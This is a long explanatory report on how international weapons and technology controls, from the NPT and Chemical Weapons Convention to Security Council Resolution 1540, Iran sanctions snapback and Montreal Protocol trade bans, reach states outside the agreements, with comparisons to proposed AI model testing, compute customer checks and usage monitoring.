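# Enforcing international technology controls against states outside the agreements

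## States outside a regime and the rule of consent

International controls on dangerous technologies rest mainly on treaties, and a treaty binds only the states that accept it. The best known are the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons of 1968 (NPT), the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 (BWC) and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 (CWC). Each is the core of a regime, which also includes the agencies, informal groups of exporting states and shared rules that govern the same technology. Governments and researchers now propose comparable controls for artificial intelligence, which states could also decline to join.

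A state's absence hardly matters to some agreements, such as a treaty between two other states to extradite each other's fugitives. But a state outside a weapons technology agreement can undo much of what the members' restraint achieves. It can build the banned weapon and threaten the members with it, or sell it to buyers anywhere. Firms and researchers can move their work there, which is known as leakage. The members also have less reason to restrain themselves. *WMD Compliance and Enforcement in a Changing Global Context* (Wunderlich, Müller and Jakob, 2021) counts the reassurance that neighbouring states are not arming among the main benefits of these regimes, and a single armed neighbour can take that reassurance away.

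### The consent rule

The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, a 1969 agreement on how states make and apply treaties, covers non-parties, which it calls "third States", in Articles 34 to 38. Under Article 34, a treaty creates neither duties nor rights for a third state without its consent. Article 35 allows a treaty to impose a duty on a third state only if the parties intend the provision to do so and the third state expressly accepts the duty in writing. The test for rights is looser, because Article 36 treats a third state as assenting to a benefit until it indicates otherwise. Once a third state has accepted a duty, the parties normally need its agreement to change or cancel it under Article 37.

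A scholarly commentary, *Article 34 General rule regarding third States*, derives the rule from the sovereignty and independence of states, and adds that it is not absolute. The main qualification, which Article 38 leaves open, is that a treaty rule may come to bind outsiders as customary international law. Such law arises when states generally follow a practice because they believe the law requires it, which is hard to establish. In the North Sea Continental Shelf cases of 1969, Denmark and the Netherlands argued that West Germany had to follow a method of dividing the seabed laid down in a convention that it had signed but never ratified. The International Court of Justice disagreed, because it looked for extensive and virtually uniform practice, including among the states with most at stake, and did not find it. On the usual view, a state is also not bound by a custom if it objects openly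 and consistently while the custom is forming.

Customary international law extends prohibitions to states outside a treaty much more readily than it extends procedures. Lawyers widely regard the ban on using chemical weapons as custom, so it binds states that never joined the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC). But the CWC's duties to declare stocks and admit inspectors need an organisation, a budget and deadlines, which custom does not provide. A duty to test AI models or to check customers is entirely procedural, so there is little reason to expect custom to extend it to outsiders.

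The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties had 118 parties in February 2026, according to its Wikipedia entry. The United States and India are not parties, though both accept parts of the Convention as binding. A state that joins the United Nations consents in advance to binding Security Council decisions under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, including decisions on matters covered by treaties it has refused to join.

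The rule of consent also applies to amendments, which under Article 40 do not bind an existing party that declines them. The nuclear regime's inspectors have faced a similar limit with the Additional Protocol, a separate agreement that gives them wider access. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), 144 states have one, well short of the NPT's membership.

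### What the NPT requires of India

India has never signed the NPT, so the treaty's duties to forgo nuclear weapons, place all nuclear material under inspection and negotiate towards disarmament do not bind it. Its nuclear tests of 1974 and 1998 therefore did not breach the treaty. Customary international law does not impose these duties on India either. India has objected to the NPT since the 1960s, and in 1996 the International Court of Justice found no comprehensive ban on the threat or use of nuclear weapons in either custom or treaty law. A customary ban on merely possessing them would be even harder to establish.

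India has accepted some nuclear duties in separate agreements. Under a 2009 agreement, it owes duties to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. The agreement covers the civilian facilities that India chose to list, but not its weapons programme.

Although the NPT does not bind India, it limits what 190 other governments may sell to India. Article I forbids the five recognised nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom) to help any other state make nuclear weapons. Article III forbids every party to supply nuclear material, or equipment for processing it, to any state other than these five unless the material comes under IAEA inspection. Both provisions cover India, because the treaty reserves nuclear-weapon status for states that had exploded a device before 1967. For the same reason, as the Arms Control Association's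 *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT) at a Glance* (2024) explains, India could join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state, which would mean giving up its arsenal.

### Outsiders, parties in breach and private actors

India, Israel and Pakistan chose to stay out of the NPT and built nuclear weapons. South Sudan, independent only since 2011, is also outside, but nobody suspects it of a nuclear programme. The states outside the CWC vary in the same way. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the CWC, reported on its approaches to the four remaining non-parties in its *Annual Report on the Implementation of the Action Plan for the Universality* (2025). Israel sent six observers to the annual conference and South Sudan sent two, while North Korea did not formally respond. Persuasion and legal help may be enough for South Sudan but have achieved nothing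 visible with North Korea.

A state that has signed a treaty but not ratified it has a limited legal duty. Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention, it must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose until it makes clear that it will not join. Israel, for example, signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993 but has not ratified it. Its signature does not subject it to the convention's inspections.

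North Korea is the only state to have announced its withdrawal from the NPT. Article X allows a party to withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. North Korea gave notice in March 1993, suspended it one day before the three months ended, and declared in January 2003 that its withdrawal would take effect the next day. The other parties have never agreed on whether this was valid. Our World in Data's *Status of countries regarding the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (2026) notes that the UN's disarmament office still lists North Korea's 1985 accession. In practice, North Korea acts as a state outside the treaty. Withdrawal is a separate problem from refusal to join, because a member can acquire technology for declared peaceful purposes and then leave with it.

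A party in breach has accepted a rule and broken it. The Soviet Union ran an enormous biological weapons programme after ratifying the BWC, even though it was one of the three governments that kept the treaty's official documents, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) At A Glance*. In its *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (2026), the United Kingdom accused Russia of breaching the CWC by using riot control agents on the battlefield in Ukraine; Russia denies using chemical weapons. The legal question is easy in such cases, but proving the breach and responding to it are hard.

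Iran shows how a party accused of breaching a treaty may come to leave it. The IAEA's Board of Governors found Iran in non-compliance in 2025, and Israel and the United States attacked it in February 2026. In September, 130 members of parliament called for withdrawal under Article X of the NPT, arguing that inspection had brought Iran no security and had helped its enemies find targets, according to the Tehran Times' *130 Iranian lawmakers call for legal process to withdraw from NPT* (2026). In late November, bills to leave were before parliament, and the chairman of its national security committee promised to pass one quickly if the leadership decided to withdraw, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Iran's parliament is ready to leave the NPT "in the shortest time"* (2026). Iran was still a party at that point. Most treaties allow withdrawal, which limits how much pressure can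 be put on a party in breach.

Many more states have signed in good faith but cannot fully meet their obligations. Dunworth (2019), in *Compliance and Enforcement in WMD-Related Treaties*, points out that the vast majority of states have never held the weapons these treaties cover, and that many joined for reputation, trade or technical cooperation. Turning treaties into national law has also become more complex and expensive. Three non-nuclear-weapon parties to the NPT (Equatorial Guinea, Guinea and Somalia) still lack the basic inspection agreement with the IAEA that the treaty requires. This probably reflects a lack of staff and urgency more than an ambition to build nuclear weapons. Lack of capacity is no legal excuse, but in practice port checks matter more to smugglers than the treaties a government has ratified.

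Private actors can work from any of these states. In 1995 the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo released sarin, a nerve agent it had made, on the Tokyo subway. Treaties like the CWC place duties on governments and reach individuals only through national law. As Dunworth explains, the CWC requires its parties to make the forbidden activities crimes under their own law. Where a state has no such law, or no police able to apply it, the treaty's prohibition does not reach people who hold the chemicals.

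### Membership in late 2026

The NPT has 191 parties with North Korea included and 190 without it. The CWC had 193 in August 2025 and the same number when its annual conference opened on 23 November 2026, according to *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague* (TASS, 2026). For the BWC, 189 is better supported than the 190 given in SIPRI's *Biological weapons and health security threats*. The United Nations counted 187 in 2024, and CBW Events, which follows the treaty's meetings, recorded Comoros and Kiribati as the 188th and 189th in 2025. *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban* (Prior, 2026) still gave 189 in November 2026. Wikipedia's entry *Biological Weapons Convention* lists the eight states outside the treaty: Chad, Djibouti, Eritrea and Israel, which have not signed, and Egypt, Haiti, Somalia and Syria, which have signed but not ratified.

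The supplier groups are informal clubs of exporting states that agree on which goods to license or refuse. The table gives their figures for 2025. All four admit members by consensus and grow slowly. As of 2025, the last state to join any of them was India, which entered the Australia Group in 2018.

| Regime | Members | Notable outsiders | Inspectors | Rule addressing outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
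| NPT | 191 with North Korea, 190 without | India, Israel, Pakistan, South Sudan; North Korea contested | Yes, from the IAEA | Parties may not supply nuclear goods without inspection |
| CWC | 193 | Egypt, Israel (signed), North Korea, South Sudan | Yes, from the OPCW | Parties restrict trade in listed chemicals with non-parties |
| BWC | 189 | Egypt (signed), Israel, Syria (signed) | None | A general ban on transfers to any recipient |
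| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 48 | India, Israel, Pakistan | None | Guidelines for members' nuclear exports |
| Australia Group (chemical and biological goods) | 42 states and the EU | China, Israel, Pakistan, Russia | None | Guidelines for members' exports |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | 35 | China, Israel, Pakistan | None | Guidelines for members' missile exports |
| Wassenaar Arrangement (conventional arms and dual-use goods) | 42 | China, Israel, Pakistan | None | Control lists that members apply at their own discretion |

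Very few states are outside the treaties, but the absence of those few causes problems. Israel is not a full party to any of the three. Egypt, which is outside two of them, has long tied its position on chemical weapons to Israel's refusal to join the NPT, so Israel's absence from the NPT helps to keep Egypt out of the chemical weapons treaty. Most states are outside the supplier groups, including China in three cases out of four, and the groups depend on their members making goods that others cannot easily get elsewhere. In every row, the rule that addresses outsiders is a rule about what members may export.

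### Three AI screening requirements

The AI controls at issue are legal duties of three kinds, and each falls on a different firm at a different moment.

A developer must test a model for dangerous abilities, or have a government body test it, before offering it to the public or publishing its parameters (the numbers set in training that determine how the model behaves). Such abilities include guiding a novice towards a biological weapon and breaking into computer networks. Unless a bad result leads to consequences, such as added safeguards or a delay, the duty to test is only a duty to keep records.

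Under customer checks, companies that rent out computing power must establish who each customer is, as a bank does when opening an account, and, for very large jobs, what the computing is for. The checks cover developers that rent computing power but not those that use their own data centres, because those developers have no provider to check them.

The company that runs an AI service must monitor how people use it. This means continually examining users' requests and the model's answers, and refusing or reporting dangerous requests. These checks work only while the model runs on machines the company controls. Anyone can copy, alter and run the published parameters of an open-weight model, so users can avoid the company's checks by running the model themselves.

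All three duties would bind private firms, so an international agreement on them would depend on national law, as the CWC does. A state that passed no such law could host the developer, the data centre or the service.

### Reach, detection and cost

Whether a mechanism works against an outsider depends on three things: whether the rule reaches the outsider, whether other states can see a violation, and whether the response hurts the outsider more than the violation benefits it. A rule can reach an outsider legally, as a Security Council order does, or practically, as an export ban does when it cuts off a state that has no obligations under the treaty. Enforcement failed for different reasons in the cases above. The NPT's ban on acquiring nuclear weapons never legally bound India. The BWC did bind the Soviet Union, but no inspectors were there to detect violations. North Korea's weapons programme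 is visible, but no response so far has hurt the government enough to make it give up the weapons.

One can put the last two questions together in a rough inequality. Let *p* be the chance that others detect a violation, *r* the chance that they respond once they have detected it, *C* the cost that the response imposes and *G* the violator's gain. A government that weighs only these things will hold back if

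*p* × *r* × *C* > *G*.

If detection and response each have a 50% chance, the penalty must be more than four times the gain to deter a violation. The values are guesses in any real case, but the formula shows why even a severe sanction may deter nobody if detection or response is unlikely. Wunderlich and colleagues identify enforcement as the weak spot of the nuclear regime because divisions in the IAEA's Board and the Security Council can block a firm reaction. Those divisions lower *r*, the chance of a response, and better inspection does not raise it.

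The inequality also assumes that states comply only when it directly serves their interest. Dunworth contrasts this "rational actor" account with normative accounts, which give weight to reputation, concern for the international system and officials' own commitment to the rules. Penalties make sense under the rational actor account, and help and persuasion under the normative ones. The rational actor account seems closer to the truth for a government determined to have the weapon. For a government that lacks inspectors or a working customs service, a larger *C* would change very little, and money and training would probably do more.

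## Security Council resolutions that bind every state

India, Israel, Pakistan, North Korea and South Sudan all belong to the United Nations, so the Security Council can issue orders that bind them even though they are outside weapons treaties. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are permanent members of the Council, and ten other states serve two-year terms.

### From a threat to peace to a binding duty

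The Council's power rests on four articles of the UN Charter. Under Article 39, the Council determines that a situation is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. The Charter does not define a threat, so the Council has wide discretion over what counts as one. Under Article 41, it then decides on measures short of armed force, such as cutting trade, transport or diplomatic relations. Article 25 obliges UN members to carry out the Council's decisions. Under Article 103, a duty under the Charter prevails over a conflicting duty under any other treaty.

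Libya challenged this priority in 1992. The Council had ordered it to comply with requests to surrender two men suspected of bombing an airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland. Libya argued that a 1971 treaty on aviation crimes allowed it to try them at home, and asked the International Court of Justice for interim protection. The Court refused because, in its preliminary view, Article 103 gave the Council's order priority over the treaty.

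A state that withdraws from a treaty such as the NPT must still comply with whatever the Security Council has required of it.

Whether a paragraph of a resolution binds states depends largely on its verb. "Decides that all States shall" creates a duty, while "calls upon" is normally a request. After the nuclear tests of 1998, the Council called upon India and Pakistan to stop their weapons programmes. In Resolution 1887 of 2009 (reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies), it called upon every state outside the NPT to join without nuclear weapons and to follow the treaty's terms in the meantime. The 2009 resolution did not invoke Chapter VII. India, Israel and Pakistan did not change their policies in response, and the Council has never made either request binding.

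### Orders to one state and laws for all

Most of the Council's binding decisions on weapons concern a single country. Resolution 1737 of 2006 required Iran to suspend uranium enrichment. Other resolutions imposed sanctions on North Korea and required Syria to destroy its chemical weapons. In each case the Council was responding to a particular government's actions, and it could lift the measures if that government changed its behavior.

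A general law names no country and has no natural end. The Council adopted the first clear example, Resolution 1373, after the attacks of September 2001, requiring every state to criminalize the financing of terrorism. In April 2004 it adopted Resolution 1540 on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Such laws apply even to states that have done nothing wrong, and they rely on each government's control over its own residents. A duty to screen AI models or customers would need the same structure.

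### What Resolution 1540 requires

The resolution responded to fears that terrorists would acquire these weapons and that private dealers were already selling the means to make them. In February 2004 the Pakistani physicist A. Q. Khan confessed on television to running a network that had supplied other states' nuclear programmes. According to the Stimson Center's *The Implementation of UN Security Council Resolution 1540*, the existing treaties were a patchwork, with different members and provisions. The Council affirmed that the spread of such weapons was a threat to international peace, invoked Chapter VII and adopted the text unanimously.

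| Paragraph | Content | Force |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No support of any kind for non-state actors that seek the weapons | Binding |
| 2 | Laws that forbid non-state actors to make, acquire, move or use the weapons, or to help or finance others who do | Binding |
| 3 | Domestic controls: accounting for materials and guarding them, policing borders, and controlling exports and trans-shipment, with penalties | Binding |
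| 4 | A committee of all Council members, and a first report from each state within six months | The committee is binding, the report a request |
| 5 | No change to rights and duties under the NPT, CWC and BWC | Rule of interpretation |
| 6–7 | National lists of controlled goods, and help for states that lack the means | Requests |
| 8–10 | Support for the treaties, dialogue, and joint action against trafficking | Requests |

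The resolution defines a non-state actor as a person or body not acting under the lawful authority of any state, so paragraphs 1 and 2 do not cover government weapons programmes. India can keep its arsenal, but it must make it a crime for an Indian company to build a bomb. The definition leaves room for dispute, because the two paragraphs would not have covered Khan if he had been acting under his government's lawful authority. Paragraph 3 is broader because it requires controls against the spread of the weapons in general and does not mention non-state actors. On its wording, a state must also control what its firms sell to foreign governments.

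Some practical details are optional. Paragraph 3 requires export controls, but paragraph 6 only recommends a list of controlled goods, and without a list customs officers can hardly know which shipments need a licence. The binding paragraphs also require "appropriate" and "effective" measures, and states disagree about what is appropriate. In 2011 the Council asked its committee to consider writing a technical guide, and in 2025 the committee approved its first, a voluntary guide to export controls.

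The 1540 Committee records each country's position in a matrix, a table that compares the resolution's requirements with the state's laws and enforcement measures. Its experts fill in the matrices from national reports and public information. The committee does not treat a matrix as a finding on compliance, and the resolution provides no sanctions for a state that does nothing. According to the Stimson Center, the experts may not approach a government without an invitation, or tell it directly how best to carry out the resolution. The resolution therefore applies to every state, but the penalty for ignoring it, *C* in the inequality above, is almost zero.

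The committee is also short of staff. In March 2026 it had six experts instead of nine, according to Security Council Report (2026), an organisation that follows the Council's work. Council members had not yet agreed who would chair the committee that year. But the committee's mandate runs until 30 November 2032. WorldECR's *Resolution 1540 renewal ‘shows Security Council flexibility’* (2022) reported that the Council voted for this extension in November 2022.

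### Laws on paper and working controls

Nearly every government has reported to the committee at least once. The 1540 Committee's *Briefing to the Security Council by the Chair* (2025) counted 185 states that had submitted reports and eight that had not, more than twenty years after the six-month deadline. Only 39 states had drawn up a voluntary action plan. The committee carried out comprehensive reviews in 2009, 2016 and 2022 and must complete the next before December 2027, according to an earlier briefing (1540 Committee, 2025). A report may describe measures that a state only intends to take, so the figure of 185 does little to show how many have working controls.

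Counts of actual legislation are much lower. *The Peddling Peril Index (PPI) 2023/2024* (Albright, Burkhard and colleagues, 2024), from the Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, scores trade controls in 200 countries, territories and other entities. It found only 76 with export laws that comprehensively covered nuclear goods and related dual-use items (goods with both civilian and military uses). Only Morocco had joined this group since the 2021 edition. In Southeast Asia, where a lot of the world's cargo changes ships, six of ASEAN's eleven members had export control laws by March 2026, according to *1540er Issue #4* (UNODA, 2026), a newsletter from the UN's disarmament office.

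The index combines 104 indicators into a score out of 1,300. The average was 579, up from 546 in 2021, and 121 of the 200 scored less than half. Twenty scored 1,000 or more, compared with six in 2021, so the trend is upward. The separate scores for the five areas it covers show where controls fall short:

| Area | Share of available points, all countries together |
|---|---|
| Legislation | 63% |
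| International commitment | 58% |
| Ability to monitor and detect trade | 54% |
| Adequacy of enforcement | 42% |
| Ability to prevent financing of proliferation | 30% |

Countries score 21 percentage points higher on their laws than on enforcing them. The exact gap depends on the indicators and weights that the researchers chose, and an outside index may underrate governments that publish little about their customs work. But it is plausible that enforcement lags behind legislation. A parliament can pass a model law in a few months, while enforcing it requires officers who can tell a controlled valve from an ordinary one, a licensing office that checks who the buyer is, and prosecutors who will take on exporters. Officials at a forum in Manila in March 2026 similarly said that licensing procedures and control lists were no longer enough to measure effectiveness.

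Weak enforcement in one country also undermines the controls of others. Albright and colleagues describe how buyers for Iran and North Korea set up in places with poor controls, order goods from advanced economies, name a false end user and ship the goods onward. Although 76 countries have comprehensive laws, smugglers still have plenty of other places to choose from, and the weakest route they can use matters more to them than the average score.

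### The objection that the Council made law for the world

During the negotiations in 2004, several states argued that the Council should not write general legislation. India, which was not then a member, had "basic concerns" about the Council's growing tendency to legislate for the international community. It objected that the Council would both define the rules and supervise them, and asked, "who will monitor the monitors?" Pakistan, then an elected member, also denied that the Council could legislate for the world.

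Critics of Resolution 1540 argued that Chapter VII is an emergency power for particular crises, and that states make general rules by negotiating treaties that each can accept or refuse. The resolution gave India and Pakistan no such choice, although both had refused the NPT for decades. The Council is also awkwardly placed to make rules about nuclear weapons, because its five permanent members are the five states that the NPT allows to have them. They can veto any rule that would apply to their own arsenals, and the resolution contains no new duty to disarm.

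In reply, the sponsors pointed partly to how they had negotiated the text. They had consulted states outside the Council, and the Council had held an open debate where non-members could speak. The resolution leaves existing treaties untouched and lets each state legislate under its own procedures. According to the Stimson Center, the drafters also responded to the concerns about legislation by adding references to work through regional and international organisations. Article 39 does not require a threat to come from one named country. A treaty might have taken a decade to negotiate, and the states of most concern could still have declined to join.

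Later practice has strengthened the reply. Pakistan voted for Resolution 1540 despite its objections, and the Council has renewed the committee's mandate several times. In February 2026, India and UNODA trained officials from nine Asian and African countries in carrying out the resolution, at India's customs academy. This is good evidence that states now accept the resolution, but weaker evidence that they would accept general legislation with inspections or penalties, since a government gives up very little by endorsing a rule that nobody enforces against it. The Council has not since tried to impose anything as broad on weapons.

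### The veto

A Council resolution needs nine votes in favour and no vote against from a permanent member. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States can therefore each block any resolution that would bind them or their allies. In 1981 the Council called upon Israel to place its nuclear facilities under IAEA inspection, but it has never ordered Israel to do so, and the United States would almost certainly veto such an order.

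Permanent members can also use the veto to end the monitoring of existing sanctions. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel of experts that had monitored the sanctions on North Korea for 14 years. The sanctions remained binding, but the Council lost its main independent source of information on who was breaking them. Britain accuses Russia of receiving North Korean missiles for its war in Ukraine, a transfer that would breach those sanctions.

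### Snapback and the Iran sanctions

Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and the Council suspended its sanctions. Western governments wanted to be able to restore the sanctions if Iran broke the deal, but expected Russia or China to veto any new resolution. The negotiators therefore agreed on a procedure known as snapback, in paragraph 11 of Resolution 2231, which was intended to prevent a veto from blocking the sanctions' return.

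UN News (2025) explains that snapback begins when a participant in the deal notifies the Council of "significant non-performance". Within 30 days, the Council must vote on a draft resolution to continue the sanctions relief. If the draft fails, the old sanctions return automatically. A single permanent member can therefore use its veto to restore sanctions, whereas a veto normally blocks them.

The United States tried to use the procedure in 2020, two years after it had left the deal. Almost all the other Council members replied that only a participant could do so, and the sanctions did not return. France, Germany and the United Kingdom, still participants, made their own notification in late August 2025. They had little time left, because the procedure was due to expire with Resolution 2231 on 18 October.

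On 19 September, the draft resolution to continue sanctions relief for Iran received four votes in favour, from Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia. Nine members voted against it, and Guyana and South Korea abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. The draft fell well short of the nine votes it needed, so the Western states did not have to use their veto. A week later, China and Russia proposed extending the deal and the resolution by six months, and lost by the same margin, according to Scoop's *UN Security Council Blocks China-Russia Resolution On Iran Sanctions* (2025). In the UN Secretariat's view, the earlier sanctions came back into force on 27 September.

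Iran, Russia and China refused to recognise the snapback. They argued that the three European governments had forfeited the right to use it by siding with the United States after it left the deal, keeping some national sanctions, and not exhausting the deal's dispute procedure. They called the notification "null and void" (Security Council Report, 2025). Russia and China added that the sanctions ended for good when Resolution 2231 expired in October.

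Britain replied that the resolution requires only that a participant give notice of an issue it *believes* to be significant non-performance. The text seems to favour this reading, since it makes the notifying state's belief the trigger and does not require the Council to decide first who was to blame for the deal's collapse. The argument that the resolution expired also depends on the other objections, because if the notification was valid, the sanctions had returned three weeks before the resolution was due to end. Still, general legal principle gives some support to the complaint that a state should not benefit from a procedure after failing to keep its own side of a bargain, and no court has ruled on the dispute.

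In practice the objectors have stopped much of the UN's enforcement. The Council's committee on Iran sanctions, named the 1737 Committee after the 2006 resolution, formally exists again, but it cannot meet because the Council has been unable to agree on a chair. China and Russia rejected all eight candidates the Secretariat proposed for the committee's panel of experts, according to diplomats quoted in The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026). In June 2026 Liberia suggested that the Secretariat report on the sanctions in the meantime, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum*.

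On 17 September 2026, Russia and China vetoed an American draft that would have extended the panel's mandate for a year. Eleven members voted for it. Britain said afterwards that the sanctions still bound every UN member, while China's ambassador told the Council that it had finished with the Iranian nuclear issue, according to the Tehran Times' *End of the 'unipolar order'*. Eight days before the veto, the IAEA's board had voted to refer Iran to the Council for non-compliance (Massoud, 2026, *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*).

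Snapback worked as its designers intended, because no permanent member could stop the sanctions from returning. Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* says the mechanism "cannot be blocked". But the procedure covered only the legal status of the sanctions. The Council still needed agreement to appoint a chair and experts, and needed Russia and China to apply the rules to their own trade with Iran.

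The device would also be hard to repeat. It could restore only measures that the Council had already adopted, and it existed because all five permanent members had agreed to it in 2015. It has since restored sanctions against the wishes of Russia and China, so both would probably demand a great deal before accepting a similar clause.

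## Trade restrictions on non-parties

Members of a treaty can put economic pressure on states outside it, without going to the Security Council, by agreeing not to trade in certain goods with them. This is consistent with the rule that a treaty binds only the states that consent to it, because only members take on duties. A non-member may still make the goods, but it can't buy them from members or sell them to members. It has little ground for complaint under customary international law, because the International Court of Justice held in Nicaragua v. United States (1986) that a state need not keep trading with another unless a treaty or some other specific obligation requires it.

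Two treaties use this method in detail: the CWC and the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 agreement to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol does not cover weapons, but economists have studied its trade rules far more closely than the CWC's.

### The CWC's three schedules

The CWC sorts the chemicals it controls into three lists, called schedules, by how dangerous they are and how much industry uses them. Chemicals with more peaceful use face looser trade rules.

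| Schedule | Example | Trade with non-parties |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sarin, which has almost no peaceful use | Forbidden |
| 2 | Thiodiglycol, an ingredient of some inks and of mustard gas | Forbidden in both directions since 29 April 2000 |
| 3 | Phosgene, a First World War weapon that plastics makers now use in bulk | Exports allowed with an end-use certificate |

According to a World Trade Organization handbook on trade controls, the Schedule 1 ban exists because these chemicals pose a high risk to the convention's purpose. The Schedule 2 ban took effect three years after the convention did, as OPCW's *Implementation of Restrictions on Transfers of Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 Chemicals* (2000) confirms, so outsiders had three years' notice. Until then, a member could still export these chemicals to an outsider that supplied an end-use certificate, as the US government set out in the Federal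 Register (1999) when it wrote the rules into American export law. Weak mixtures and ordinary consumer goods are exempt.

For Schedule 3 chemicals, the government of the importing country must certify that the buyer will use them only for permitted purposes and will not pass them on. It must also state the quantities, the uses and the names of the users. No international inspector can visit a plant in a non-party to see where the chemicals went, so the certificate's reliability depends on the government that signs it.

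Some members are not equipped to apply these rules. OPCW (2024) counted 130 parties, or 67%, whose national law fully covered the reporting of Schedule 2 transfers in July 2023, and the shares for Schedules 1 and 3 were almost the same. The Schedule 1 share was 69%, up from 65% in July 2020 (OPCW 2021). A government that does not require its firms to report exports cannot easily tell whether they have sold to a non-party. Most of the large chemical exporters have such laws, so the missing laws probably matter more for trans-shipment than for production.

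### Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol controls nearly a hundred substances. The best known are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers once used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam. The UN Environment Programme's *Article 4*, the current text of the trade rules, requires each party to ban imports of the original CFCs from non-parties from January 1990, and exports to them from January 1993. Amendments added similar bans for other substances. The parties also agreed to list products that contain CFCs, such as refrigerators, and to stop importing the listed products from non-parties.

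The negotiators also considered banning products made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with a CFC solvent. Customs officers can find the coolant in a refrigerator, but they cannot tell how a factory cleaned a circuit board. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) recounts that experts judged the ban impracticable and the parties never adopted it.

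The 1987 wording was milder towards exporters. UNEP's *Article 4*, as first adopted, applied the export ban only to parties with developing-country status. Industrial countries faced an accounting rule instead (treaty text printed in East Germany's Gesetzblatt der DDR, 1989). The Protocol limits a country's consumption, defined as production plus imports minus exports, and from 1993 countries could no longer subtract exports to non-parties. A country that made 100 tonnes and sold 20 to a non-party had to record consumption of 100 tonnes instead of 80, so the sale used up part of its own allowance.

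Paragraph 8 of Article 4 lets members trade with a non-party as if it had joined, provided a meeting of the parties finds that it fully complies with the limits and the trade rules and has submitted data to prove it. A state that controls its CFCs but objects to signing treaties can therefore avoid the restrictions. Under paragraph 9, a state that has joined the Protocol but rejected the controls on a particular substance counts as a non-party for that substance. An amendment still cannot bind a party that declines it, but that party now faces trade restrictions on the substances the amendment controls.

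Poorer states also received money. Under a 1990 amendment, rich countries pay into a Multilateral Fund that covers developing countries' compliance costs. Barrett reports that contributions had reached $2.27 billion by July 2007, and that developing countries had easier limits at first but the same final targets. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after the parties had agreed to set up the fund.

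### The tipping point

Barrett has used game theory to explain how such a trade rule can fill a treaty. A simplified version needs four quantities. Joining brings a state a benefit *b*, such as cleaner air or less skin cancer from its own cuts, and costs it *c*. Each member refuses to trade with outsiders, and that trade is worth *t* per member. If *k* states have already joined, a state that stays out loses *tk*. It will join when

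*b* + *tk* > *c*.

With *b* = 1, *c* = 5 and *t* = 1, the decision depends entirely on how many others are in:

| Members already in (*k*) | Benefit plus trade kept (1 + *k*) | Cost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5 | Stay out |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | Stay out |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | Indifferent |
| 5 | 6 | 5 | Join |
| 10 | 11 | 5 | Join |

The tipping point is four members. In a group of three, each member has two partners, so membership brings a benefit of 3 and a burden of 5, and the group falls apart. In a group of six, each member has five partners and wants to stay, and every newcomer makes staying outside worse for the rest. The same states, with the same interests, can therefore all end up inside the treaty or all outside it. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* describes how, as more countries signed the treaty on CFCs, the refrigerant market left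 to the others shrank until they had little choice but to join.

No state wants to be bound by a treaty that only a few others have joined. A treaty can remove that risk by taking effect only once enough states have ratified it. The Montreal Protocol required at least eleven ratifications from states that together accounted for at least two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the controlled substances.

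A state that joins must also stop trading with those still outside, a loss the simple version leaves out. *Coordination vs. Voluntarism and Enforcement in Sustaining International Environmental Cooperation* (2021), a set of Ruhr University Bochum lecture slides on Barrett's later work, includes this loss in the payoffs. In a world of ten states, a newcomer would give up trade with 9 − *k* others. With the numbers above, it would then join only once seven states were in, instead of five. The early members bear most of this loss, because almost all other states are still outside when they sign.

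### Whether members will carry out the threat

A trade ban also deprives the members of sales and supplies. If they would rather keep trading, outsiders have no reason to believe the threat. Barrett notes that severe punishments are the least believable because they usually also do more harm to those who impose them.

Leakage made the threat of a trade ban believable for CFCs. If members had cut production while buying freely from outsiders, factories would have moved abroad and the ozone layer would have gained little. A ban on trade stopped this. If a member loses 1 unit by refusing to trade with an outsider but would lose 2 through leakage, it is better off applying the ban even if the outsider never joins. If it would lose only half a unit through leakage, it will be tempted to make an exception. The CWC's members can apply a ban even more easily, because they give up little trade with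 the four outsiders and the chemicals they withhold could come back as weapons.

Barrett contrasts this with the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which set emission limits for industrial countries but included no trade restrictions. Its main penalty required a country that exceeded its limit to make up the excess in the next period, with 30% added. The country had to impose this penalty on itself, and it could insist on a generous new limit before agreeing to continue. The United States never ratified the agreement, and Canada ratified it but was about 30% over its target in 2005. Barrett thinks an effective trade rule would also have to cover members that ignore their obligations, or states would join and not comply.

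### Climate clubs

*Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) returns to the idea of using trade to get countries to join a costly treaty. Members of a climate club adopt a common minimum price on carbon emissions and put a uniform tariff on imports from every country outside. The tariff is meant only to make non-membership expensive. It does not depend on how much carbon went into a product, so customs officers do not have to calculate that amount.

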